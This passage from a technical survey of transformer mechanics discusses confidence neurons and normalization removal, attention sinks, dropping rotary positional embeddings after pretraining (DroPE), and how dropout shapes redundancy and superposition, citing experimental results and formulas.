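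This is a form of hedging. If the top token is correct, the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.263. If it is wrong, the loss falls from 2.127 to 1.463. The change lowers the average loss if such predictions are wrong more than about 17% of the time.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by separating two effects of a neuron. For the total effect, they mean-ablated the neuron and measured the absolute change in loss. For the direct effect, they did the same but kept the final σ at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through normalization is then

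1 − direct effect/total effect

For 100 random neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects were about the same. For six confidence neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it. The neurons that wrote most strongly to the ignored directions also acted most through normalization. Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B have similar neurons, though the effects varied between models. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism doesn't need centring.

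Stolfo and colleagues tested one of these confidence neurons on repeated text. They gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model predicts the second copy very confidently, using attention heads that find what followed a token the first time. When the researchers kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%. Disabling the strongest of the copying heads made the neuron much less active. The neuron was therefore responding to the copying and limiting the resulting confidence.

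### The same neurons without normalization

If confidence neurons work through the final σ, they should stop working when a constant replaces it. Baroni and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Medium. They ranked the neurons in the last MLP by the size of each neuron's output weights divided by how unevenly the neuron would directly affect the logits. The same three neurons ranked highest in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the model without normalization.

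Mean-ablating each neuron changed the loss in the original model, changed it less in the control, and had no measurable effect in the model without normalization. Ablating all three neurons together in the original model lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%, so average loss is a poor indicator of whether this mechanism is present.

After the neurons stopped working, they kept their large weights and still wrote mainly to directions that the unembedding ignores. These weights are left over from before normalization was removed. Stolfo and colleagues had reasoned that such large weights must be useful, because weight decay during training steadily shrinks weights that do not help. That reasoning is sensible for a model at the end of ordinary training, but it fails here because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning were too few to shrink the weights.

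### Why the models are overconfident

The models without normalization are also less well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives predictions a probability of 80%, for example, they are correct 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, removing normalization lowered the average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53 and raised the calibration error to 0.034.

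Baroni and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.0019 for the original model, with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The estimate is probably a misprint for 0.019, because 0.0019 lies outside the interval and they report an error of 0.022 for the original GPT-2 XL. If so, the error rose by about 80% rather than eighteenfold.

Losing the confidence neurons explains part of this at most. Ablating the top three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered its entropy by just over 3%, while the entropy of the model without normalization was about 12% lower. Other, weaker confidence neurons could account for some of the difference. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control gave it about the same entropy as the model without normalization, 2.785, but their losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly as much as before the ablation. Baroni and colleagues therefore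 doubt that the disabled neurons are the full explanation.

Fine-tuning may also contribute, because the figures above compare GPT-2 Medium without normalization to the original model instead of the fine-tuned control. For GPT-2 XL, Baroni and colleagues also give figures for the control. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its average loss would equal its average entropy, so a loss above the entropy is a sign of overconfidence.

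| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Without normalization | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

By this measure, fine-tuning alone added 0.036 to the overconfidence, and removing normalization added only another 0.005, within the measurement error. The model without normalization had higher entropy than the control. Its calibration error was slightly higher, but the increase was much smaller than in GPT-2 Medium. One reason may be that confidence neurons act differently in GPT-2 XL, since ablating the top three in the original model changed its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

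A third explanation is the pressure towards larger logits that *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* describes. Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss does not counteract this pressure. Kanavalau and colleagues did not measure calibration, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. One could test it by dividing all the logits by a single number chosen on separate text, which would correct a general inflation of the logits but could not replace adjustments that differ from token to token. One could also measure calibration in Kanavalau and colleagues' models that kept only the final normalization, where confidence neurons should still work.

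Baroni and colleagues suggest a fourth possibility, that attention layers and MLPs throughout the network now receive more variable inputs and so represent uncertainty less well. Some evidence supports looking beyond the last layer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, found that several models correct their confidence over a series of upper layers when answering multiple-choice questions. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change a model's confidence by moving its predictions towards or away from each token's general frequency. These neurons act on the logits directly, so they should not need normalization.

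Baroni and colleagues still listed the cause of the overconfidence as an open question in their 2026 conference presentation. Removing normalization disables the confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium, but it is unclear how much of the calibration error this causes.

### First tokens and attention sinks

In many language models, the first token's vector is far longer than the others, and many attention heads put a large share of their attention on this token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token has useful information for it. Stolfo and colleagues note that inactive heads often attend to the first token. Sinks may also keep the network from mixing information between tokens too much.

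Baroni and colleagues found that in both the original GPT-2 Medium and the fine-tuned control, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early attention layer. In the model without normalization, the length stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout the network. With a fixed divisor, the long vector would have given later layers an input roughly nine times as large as usual. The auxiliary loss also discourages such differences in length, but the researchers saw the jump disappear even when they didn't use that loss.

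Far fewer of the sinks disappeared. Baroni and colleagues found that 55.3% of heads in the original model gave the first token at least 30% of their attention, compared with 45.3% in the model without normalization. Most sinks in this trained network therefore do not depend on an unusually long vector.

Normalization also makes it unlikely that a vector's length attracts attention directly, because each head computes its keys after the division by σ. Length could still help indirectly by keeping the vector's direction stable. If a layer adds a vector of length 100 at right angles, it turns a vector of length 3,600 by 1.6° and one of length 400 by 14°. The longer vector would therefore be easier to recognize for a head in a later layer that identifies the first token by its direction.

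The experiment provides less evidence about how sinks form. The original network developed its sinks while the first token's vector was long, and fine-tuning only had to preserve enough of the vector's direction for the heads to keep attending to that token. A model that never had normalization might develop fewer sinks, or different ones. The count also uses a fixed threshold, so a head could give the first token much less attention and still count as having a sink. Because the comparison is with the original model, fine-tuning alone may account for some of the ten-point fall.

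### What normalization lets attention do

Normalization also affects which attention patterns a layer can produce. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) distinguishes the role of centring from that of scaling. Centring makes every vector perpendicular to the uniform vector. A query that points along the uniform vector then has a score of zero with every key, so the head attends to all tokens equally. This helps the model compute majority, which requires counting over the whole input.

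Scaling matters because some keys could otherwise never receive the most attention. Leaving out centring, take the three keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). A query (a, b) gives them scores of 2a, 2b and a + b. The third score is always the average of the other two, so no query can make it the highest. Scaling the third key to the same length as the others turns it into (1.41, 1.41). The query (1, 1) now gives scores of 2, 2 and 2.83, so the third key receives the most attention. Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, where no point is an average of other points.

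Brody and colleagues found that transformers benefit from both properties in language modeling and in computing majority. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers by hand, notes that some proofs about what transformers can compute rely on layer normalization.

The results on GPT-2 do not contradict this. The models without normalization still centre their vectors, and fine-tuning made the vectors' lengths more similar, so the weights now do part of what the division did. Unreachable keys are also less likely in practice than in a two-dimensional example, because a point rarely lies between the others in a space with many dimensions. Normalization may make some attention patterns easier to learn without being the only way to produce them.

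### Rare failures and average losses

Removing normalization failed most clearly in GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered Pile, Baroni and colleagues measured an average loss of 130.2 for the model without normalization, compared with 2.44 for the original. The two models' median losses were much closer, at 1.09 and 1.01. Three of 10,000 sequences caused the high average, with losses on single tokens reaching about 5 million.

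The trouble began near characters that never occurred in the text used for fine-tuning, such as tabs and page breaks. It then spread to ordinary text, such as the words "may" and "be" in a legal document, which had losses above 1,000. These characters are rare only in OpenWebText. Tabs, for example, are common in computer code.

The final normalization would have made losses of this size impossible. After centring and division, a vector with d entries has length √d, which is 40 in GPT-2 XL. For any two tokens i and j, the difference between their logits therefore satisfies

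|zᵢ − zⱼ| ≤ √d·‖γ ⊙ (wᵢ − wⱼ)‖ + |β·(wᵢ − wⱼ)|

where wᵢ and wⱼ are their unembedding vectors and γ and β are the final gain and shift. The right-hand side does not depend on the input. With a fixed divisor there is no such limit, and an unusually long stream vector can produce an equally extreme prediction.

Normalization can also limit runaway behavior inside a network. *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) studies models that apply the same block repeatedly. As the activations grow, a normalized block becomes less sensitive to changes in them. At the stable states Buehlmaier checked, this made small disturbances eventually die out. Such a model may depend on normalization at inference more than GPT-2 does, because any growth in one pass through the block feeds into the next.

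Kanavalau and colleagues' version, with all normalizations replaced, had an average loss of 2.65 on the same unfiltered text, so removing normalization does not inevitably cause the extreme failure seen in GPT-2 XL. But unfamiliar characters still caused problems. The table shows how far each model's loss exceeded the fine-tuned control's, with and without the sequences that contain such characters.

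| Model and method | Filtered Pile | Unfiltered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Large, staged removal | +0.009 | +0.127 |
| Large, gate, final normalization kept | −0.016 | +0.163 |
| Large, gate, all removed | −0.026 | +0.031 |
| XL, staged removal | +0.017 | +127.8 |
| XL, gate, final normalization kept | +0.002 | +0.063 |
| XL, gate, all removed | +0.018 | +0.183 |

In all six cases, the gap was larger on the unfiltered text. This happened even when the final normalization was kept, so the internal normalizations probably also help with unfamiliar inputs. The pattern is weaker in GPT-2 Medium, where the gap grew clearly only with staged removal, from 0.063 to 0.083. In GPT-2 Small, the gap was smaller on the unfiltered text for all three methods. Each entry comes from only one model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

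GPT-2 XL's failure was easy to notice only because the losses were so extreme. If removing normalization had instead raised the loss from 1 to 10 on one token in 10,000, the average would have risen by only 0.0009, less than the differences between runs with different training settings, even though the model had lost almost all its ability to predict those tokens. Testing on OpenWebText would not reveal even the extreme failure, because the characters that trigger it never appear there.

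## Removing positional embeddings after pretraining

A language model can lose its positional embeddings late in training and still predict ordinary text about as well as before. Prediction still requires information about word order, so other parts of the network have to supply it.

### How attention gets word order

Matching queries with keys does not depend on word order, so the first attention layer of a model without positional information computes the same result for the last word of "the dog bit the man today" and "the man bit the dog today".

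GPT-2 adds its positional embeddings once, before the first layer, but most newer models use rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), which act inside each attention head. The head splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query at position i and a key at position j is

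sᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀ R^(j−i) kⱼ / √d

where R is the rotation for one step and d is the number of entries in a key. Both arrows turn, so the rotation between them depends only on the distance between the tokens. Pair m turns by 10,000^(−2(m−1)/d) radians per token. With d = 64, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a turn.

Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) in one pair. In the fastest pair, their dot product is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.42 at distance 2. In the slowest pair, it is still 0.9999 at distance 100. Fast pairs can therefore pick out an exact distance, while slow pairs suit matching by content. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues found this division in Google's Gemma 7B, where heads that attend to the current or previous token rely mostly on the fastest pairs (*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional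 Encodings useful?*, 2024).

Language models have a second source of information about token order, the causal mask. It stops each token from attending to later ones, so the token at position i can attend to exactly i tokens, including itself. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that this lets the first layer of a model without positional embeddings (a NoPE model) compute every token's exact position. For example, a head could attend equally to all available tokens, with a value of 1 for the special token that starts the text and 0 for all others. Its output at position i is then 1/i, which the MLP can convert into a code for i.

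Trained NoPE models learn something about position. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) found that these models were competitive with standard ones, and that small predictors could recover positions from their internal vectors. But they may not learn everything the proof allows. In experiments with data that favoured certain positions, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that models with only the mask learned to prefer the beginning of a sequence but not the end, while models with rotary embeddings learned both preferences.

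### Why training is slower without them

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, argue that NoPE models can represent position but are slow to learn to use it. They measure how strongly a head follows a positional pattern by

A = (1/T) Σᵢ Σ_{j≤i} cᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ, with Σ_{j≤i} cᵢⱼ = 0 for every i

Here T is the length of the text, αᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, and the numbers cᵢⱼ describe the pattern. For attention to the previous token, c is positive at j = i − 1 and negative elsewhere. A head that spreads its attention evenly has A = 0.

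Their simplest example is a text of identical tokens. Without positional embeddings, all the keys are the same, so every head attends evenly and αᵢⱼ = 1/i. The vectors that the head averages are also the same, so its output is the same at every position. MLPs and normalization treat each token separately, so the next layer again receives identical vectors. Changing the query and key weights, W_Q and W_K, makes no difference, and therefore

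∂L/∂W_Q = ∂L/∂W_K = 0 and A = 0

With rotary embeddings, attention varies with distance even on this text, so A can be nonzero and changes with the weights. A rotary model still would not learn from the text, because averaging identical vectors gives the same output whatever the attention weights are, which makes the gradient of the loss zero. Gelberg and colleagues remark that this gradient vanishes only without rotary embeddings, but that contradicts their own argument that the outputs stay constant.

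They extend the argument to texts of nearly identical token vectors. Let Δ be the largest distance between any token's vector and the average of the vectors up to that token or a later one. If Δ is at most a small number ε in the first layer at the start of training, then with high probability every layer satisfies

Δ ≤ C₁ε, |A| ≤ C₂ε, ‖∂A/∂W_Q‖ ≤ C₃ε and ‖∂A/∂W_K‖ ≤ C₃ε

The constants depend on the number of layers and heads but not on the length of the text. Similar vectors produce nearly even attention, which averages them almost evenly and keeps them similar. Positional patterns can therefore develop only slowly at first.

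Ordinary text probably does not meet the condition. Gelberg and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a new model's embeddings are small random numbers, but the model normalizes these before the first attention layer. The vectors (0.02, −0.02) and (−0.02, 0.02) are close together, but RMSNorm turns them into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are much farther apart. The researchers' measurements are better evidence. In untrained networks, the gradients of A towards current-token and previous-token attention were larger with rotary embeddings than without them in every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The NoPE model also had a higher loss throughout training.

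Training may not need much explicit information about position. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that applying rotary embeddings to as few as 10% of the dimensions could match applying them to all dimensions. Training without them was slower, and the loss could spike suddenly.

### Dropping the rotations near the end

DroPE, a method from Gelberg and colleagues, removes the rotations from every layer at once and then continues training on texts of the original length. They tested it on a model with 494 million parameters, using texts of 1,024 tokens and about a million tokens per step.

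| Steps with rotary embeddings | Steps without | Validation perplexity | Loss above the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 21.72 | – |
| 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 | 0.0005 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 16,000 | 23.77 | 0.090 |

Removing rotary embeddings after 8,000 training steps gave the network four times as long to adapt as removing them after 14,000, but the network ended up worse. The embeddings were therefore still helping in the second half of training.

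For the last 2,000 steps, Gelberg and colleagues restarted the learning rate with a new warmup to a peak of 0.001, compared with 0.0003 in the original training. A network that kept its rotations but had the same restart might have scored better than 21.72, so the near-tie between the first two rows does not prove that removing the rotations did no harm.

They also applied DroPE to finished models. SmolLM-360M, a small open model pretrained on 600 billion tokens, averaged 53.1% on six multiple-choice benchmarks before its positional embeddings were removed and 53.4% after the longest retraining, on about 120 billion tokens. SmolLM-1.7B went from 60.3% to 60.6% after retraining on 20 billion tokens. Neither comparison includes a model that kept its positional embeddings and received the same amount of extra training.

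According to Sakana AI's announcement of the work, retraining takes less than 1% of the original pretraining budget. SmolLM-360M did recover 95% of its performance within that limit, but its full retraining runs used 5% to 20%, and SmolLM-1.7B's used 2%.

In the longer runs on SmolLM-360M, Gelberg and colleagues added QK-norm, which rescales each query and key to a standard size before the head compares them. This keeps the attention scores from growing too large. The table shows the final loss in a separate test of QK-norm's effect.

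| Peak learning rate | With QK-norm | Without QK-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.496 | 6.334 |
| 0.0003 | 2.555 | 2.530 |
| 0.00003 | 3.102 | 2.713 |

DroPE works without QK-norm at moderate learning rates, but the highest rate gave the lowest loss and required QK-norm. The best version of this model therefore has no positional embeddings but does have QK-norm, another component added to help training. Like layer normalization, QK-norm divides by a number computed from each token, so it cannot be fully folded into the weights.

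### Texts longer than those in training

The practical reason to remove rotary embeddings is that they work badly on texts longer than those in training. The slowest pairs of dimensions never complete a turn during training, so longer texts produce angles that the model has not seen. The usual remedy is to slow these pairs down, to half the speed or less for a text twice as long, but this disturbs the heads that match content over long distances.

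Attention heads that use the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions in rotary embeddings have less trouble with sequences longer than those in training. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained small transformers to output the token three places back, on sequences of at most 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, accuracy was still 100% with rotary embeddings but fell to 37% with a learned vector for each position.

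Gelberg and colleagues tested retrieval by hiding a seven-digit number in a long text and asking the model for it. The table shows the percentage of numbers that SmolLM-360M found at multiples of its original 2,048-token context length. The first three methods keep the rotations but slow them down.

| Method | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE-NTK | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
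| LongRoPE2 | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

The researchers did not train the DroPE model on longer texts, but they made one adjustment for length, multiplying its attention scores by 1 + 0.103 ln s, where s is the ratio of the new length to the old. They had tuned this factor on separate long texts. At eight times the original length, the factor is 1.21, which makes attention more concentrated.

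The advantage is much smaller on a broader range of tasks. SmolLM-360M averaged 13.8 with DroPE and 13.1 with YaRN across all of LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. On three LongBench tasks, Llama2-7B averaged 26.1 with DroPE and 21.9 with RoPE-NTK, the better of the two scaling methods tested.

Another group has since used DroPE in a released model with 7 billion parameters. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares DroPE with YaRN on RULER, a long-text benchmark. Both versions had trained on long texts. DroPE scored 0.6 to 1.6 points lower than YaRN on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but at 64,000 tokens it scored 85.0 and YaRN scored 76.9. Three quarters of the model's layers are recurrent, meaning that they process tokens in order, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that these layers reduce its need for rotary embeddings. The result is therefore weaker evidence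 about ordinary transformers, which have only the causal mask to provide information about order once positional embeddings are removed.

### What takes over from the rotations

Folding cannot remove rotary embeddings, because no constant can replace the word-order information they provide in the way that one could replace σ in layer normalization. The rotation between a query and a key changes with their distance, while fixed query and key matrices give the same two vectors the same score at any distance. Removing the rotations immediately changes the learned function, so the remaining weights have to adapt. *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* (2026) rules out DroPE because its own method keeps the language model's weights fixed.

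The original model could therefore have used its rotary embeddings even though DroPE succeeds in removing them. In an ordinary transformer, the causal mask and the weights that use it must have taken over the embeddings' role during retraining.

Removing positional embeddings after pretraining does not work for image transformers, which normally have no causal mask. Without the embeddings, they cannot tell how the patches of an image are arranged, however long they train. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that setting the positional embedding of DeiT-III, an image classifier, to zero without retraining reduced its accuracy from 84.6% to 23.5%. Later layers did not rebuild the missing information.

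The same work shows that position information can be present in a form the network cannot use. When the researchers shuffled the positional embeddings among the patches, a decoder could still identify 99.7% of positions in an early layer, but the network's accuracy fell by 52 points. So even if positions can be decoded from a DroPE model's internal vectors, its attention heads may not use them.

### Previous-token heads

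Heads that attend to the previous token are a good test of what moved, because a first-layer head cannot do this reliably without positional embeddings. Barbero and colleagues prove it with a text that consists of a start token and then the same token twice. At the third position, both copies get the same score, a, and the start token gets some other score, a₀. Each copy's share of the attention is then

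α = exp(a)/(exp(a₀) + 2·exp(a)) < 1/2

With rotary embeddings, the share can be made as close to 1 as desired. One way is to use the same vector for every query and that vector rotated by one step for every key, so that a query and key line up exactly when the key is one token back. Gemma 7B has a previous-token head of this kind in its first layer.

Retraining could not preserve such a head in the first layer after the rotations are removed. The head could reappear in a later layer, because the first layer can use the mask to give the two copies different vectors. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that NoPE models can represent both absolute and relative position, and Barbero and colleagues limit their proof to a head working alone. If the head did reappear later, heads that depend on a previous-token head's output might also have to move to later layers. Gelberg and colleagues did not trace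 individual heads through the removal, so it is unclear whether this happens.

A small experiment by David Africa, *Massive Activations in DroPE* (2026), gives some indirect evidence. Africa compared Llama-2-7B with its DroPE version and counted unusually large values in the queries and keys. The DroPE version had 39% fewer in its queries and 11% fewer in its keys. Setting the dimensions with these values to zero raised perplexity from 1.3 to 1,509 in the original, but only from 1.5 to 23 in the DroPE version. Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero barely changed perplexity in either model.

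Africa suggests that the remaining large values are leftovers from rotary training that no longer do anything. The fifteenfold rise in perplexity is evidence against that, though zero ablation can exaggerate how much a network uses a component. According to earlier work that Africa cites, these values lie mainly in the slow pairs, so they are probably more relevant to matching by content than to previous-token heads.

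Africa's results also suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model lost some ability after DroPE. The original model found a hidden five-digit number in all 20 trials, while the DroPE version found it in 12. On 100 film reviews, the DroPE version classified 30% correctly, compared with 44% for the original. These samples are small, but Gelberg and colleagues' comparison on standard benchmarks covers only the two SmolLM models.

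Removing rotary embeddings from only some heads may work better than removing them from all. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models from the start with both rotary heads and heads without positional embeddings (NoPE heads). The NoPE heads were better at locating distant information but spread their attention widely, while the rotary heads were more focused. Adding noise to the rotary heads did more damage than adding it to the NoPE heads, and three rotary heads for every NoPE head usually worked best. The two kinds of head developed these differences while being trained together, so removing rotary embeddings from some heads of an already trained model might not produce the same differences.

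## Dropout and the redundancy it leaves

Dropout never runs in the finished network, so there is nothing to remove. It can still affect that network, because switching it off changes the size of the numbers that later layers receive, and training with it may produce weights that store the same information in several places.

### What changes when dropout stops

During training, dropout sets each entry of a vector u to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p:

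Drop(u)ᵢ = bᵢ·uᵢ/(1 − p)

Here bᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and the training program draws new values at every step. At inference, the network uses u itself.

Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average the same. With p = 0.5, a unit with a value of 4 becomes 8 half the time and 0 half the time, so its mean is still 4. But its mean square doubles, from 16 to (64 + 0)/2 = 32. In general, dropout multiplies the mean square by 1/(1 − p).

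Dropout changes the output of a normalization that follows it, because normalization divides by the size of the whole vector. Suppose every entry of a long vector is 4. Without dropout, RMSNorm divides by 4 and every entry becomes 1. Dropout at rate 0.5 sets about half the entries to 0 and doubles the rest to 8. RMSNorm then divides by about √32 = 5.66, so the entries become 0 or 1.41 and average 0.71. The next layer therefore trains on inputs that average 0.71 but receives inputs of 1 at inference.

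The mismatch is usually smaller in a transformer. Dropout normally acts on each layer's output just before it joins the residual stream, so most of the stream passes through untouched. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, showed that dropout in this position multiplies the average input to the next linear layer by about

c = 1/√(1 + κ·p/(1 − p))

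where κ is the mean square of the latest output divided by that of the whole stream. If κ is 0.1, c is 0.994 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.979 at a rate of 0.3. Earlier outputs also went through dropout, so these small differences can add up over many layers.

Moving dropout to a point after the normalization, directly before the linear layer, keeps the average input the same in training and at inference. The variance is still too high during training. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore also tried a version called VPAD, which replaces each normalized entry x̂ᵢ by α·bᵢ·x̂ᵢ + β, with

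α = σ/√((1 − p)(σ² + pμ²)) and β = μ(1 − α(1 − p))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's normalized entries. If the entries are 1 and −1 in equal numbers and p = 0.5, then α = 1.41 and β = 0. The surviving entries become 1.41 or −1.41, and the mean square stays at 1.

### Dropout and longer texts

Vasylenko and colleagues tested the three versions on SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion parameters that had been trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens. They limited its rotary attention layers to a window of the nearest 4,000 tokens, trained it on another billion tokens in texts of the original length, and then tested it on longer texts. The table shows scores out of 100 for finding a hidden item in a text and for RULER, the broader long-text benchmark. The dropout rate was 0.3.

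| Further training | Hidden item, 8,000 tokens | Hidden item, 256,000 tokens | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 8,000 tokens | RULER, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalization | 82.2 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalization | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

The better performance on long texts is a lasting effect of dropout, but dropout also lowered RULER scores at the original length by 6 to 9 points. A VPAD rate of 0.1 reduced that loss to 3 points, but the score at 32,000 tokens was only 2.0.

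These results are good evidence that dropout helped, but weaker evidence that the mismatch explains why its position matters, because position also changes how much noise dropout adds. Dropout after normalization hides part of everything a layer reads. At the same rate, dropout before normalization adds much less noise because it hides part of only the latest output. Comparing VPAD with ordinary dropout in the same position is a cleaner test. VPAD cut the average error in the variance from about 33% to 8%, but raised RULER scores on longer texts by only 2 to 4 points. In Mamba2, a recurrent language model, both kinds of dropout greatly improved retrieval from long texts, and neither was consistently better on RULER.

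### Pretraining without dropout

Dropout was designed to reduce overfitting, which is a small risk for a model that sees each training text only once. GPT-2 and BERT used a dropout rate of 0.1, while reports on newer models such as LLaMA don't mention dropout.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether it is right to leave out dropout. They trained BERT models with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1, and Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters with rates of 0 and 0.3. Some of the Pythia models used early dropout, which stops after the first 35% of training. Earlier research had found that early dropout could help networks fit their training data.

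The models without dropout did best on every measure. They had a lower loss, and the Pythia models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After fine-tuning, the BERT model without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than none. In a further test on the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

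Vasylenko and colleagues' results partly agree with Liu and colleagues' advice to leave out dropout. When they trained models from scratch, dropout in its usual place before normalization did worse on long texts than training with neither dropout nor weight decay. Dropout after normalization did better than both. Liu and colleagues did not test that position, or texts longer than those in training, so their advice may not hold for models that have to read much longer texts.

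#### Editing facts

Liu and colleagues also asked whether dropout changes how a model stores facts. They took facts that can be phrased in several ways, such as who holds a certain position, and tried to edit BERT to give a different answer. They then tested the edited model on phrasings they had not used for the edit.

The experiments used two editing methods, MEND and ReFT. MEND trains a small extra network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change in the model's weights. ReFT leaves the weights alone and learns a small change to apply to the model's internal vectors as it runs. After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on the model trained without dropout than on the one trained with it, a statistically significant difference over five runs. ReFT worked about equally well on both.

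Their explanation is that dropout produces several independent copies of a fact. Because any connection may be missing at a given training step, the network benefits from having more than one route from "the capital of France" to "Paris". An edit to the weights then has to change every copy, or the old answer may return when the question is phrased differently. ReFT changes the vectors passed to later layers, so it might override several copies at once.

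The editing results fit this explanation but do not establish it, partly because nobody located the copies. Liu and colleagues avoided the usual methods for finding where a fact is stored because earlier work had found them unreliable. The model without dropout was also a better language model overall, which could make it easier to edit for other reasons. A more direct test would be to disable the weights that seem to hold a fact and check whether the dropout-trained model still produces the fact more often than the model trained without dropout. The editing tests used only BERT, so the result may not apply to models that predict the next token.

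### Spreading features over neurons

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, give a theoretical reason to expect redundancy. They treat a network as a noisy channel that carries information from layer to layer. Suppose that each of N layers loses a share D of its neurons to dropout, and that the channel could carry an amount of information C without noise. If every neuron carries different information, each layer loses another share D, and the amount that gets through is about

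C(1 − D)^N

If the network stores its information redundantly, each layer can restore what the previous one lost. The amount that gets through is then about

C(1 − D)

With D = 0.1 and 12 layers, that is 28% of C without redundancy and 90% with it. The simplest form of redundancy is to spread each feature (a property of the input that the network represents) over several neurons. Dropout removes a feature carried by one neuron 10% of the time, but completely removes a feature carried by three neurons only 0.1% of the time. Because the network has a limited number of neurons, each then tends to carry part of several features. Such neurons are called polysemantic and are hard to interpret individually.

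Marshall and Kirchner looked for this redundancy in networks that compress and reconstruct images. When neurons carry redundant information, their activations vary together, so a few directions account for most of the variance in a layer. Higher dropout rates concentrated the variance in fewer directions. In later layers, the variance also fell off in a step, as it would in an error-correcting code. This evidence concerns whole layers and does not show how many features any particular neuron carries.

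The argument also applies less directly to transformers. Dropout usually zeroes part of a layer's output once, as it enters the residual stream, and does not erase information already there. The information loss therefore need not compound from layer to layer, so there is less pressure to store everything redundantly.

#### Fewer features in small networks

If dropout makes neurons share features, one might expect the network to pack in more features overall. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found the opposite. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then computed an effective number of features:

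F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is only 2.6. When F is larger than the number of neurons, the layer is in superposition, which means that it represents more features than it could keep fully separate.

Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three parity tasks at once. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, F fell by up to half, and it fell most in the narrowest networks.

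The two findings are compatible because a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has 12 neurons and each carries one feature, for a total of 12 features. Now suppose that dropout leads the network to spread each feature over three neurons, and that each neuron carries two features. The layer has 24 places and each feature takes up three, so there is room for only 8 features. Every neuron is now polysemantic, but the layer represents fewer features than before. A wider layer has more room to spare, which would explain why the wider networks lost fewer features.

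Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less of the task. Bereska and colleagues call the result preliminary. To separate the two explanations, one could compare networks with different dropout rates but equal accuracy, and count how many neurons carry each feature.

### Self-repair and backup heads

In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one. Dropout seemed a likely cause, because a network trained with random parts missing might learn to work without them.

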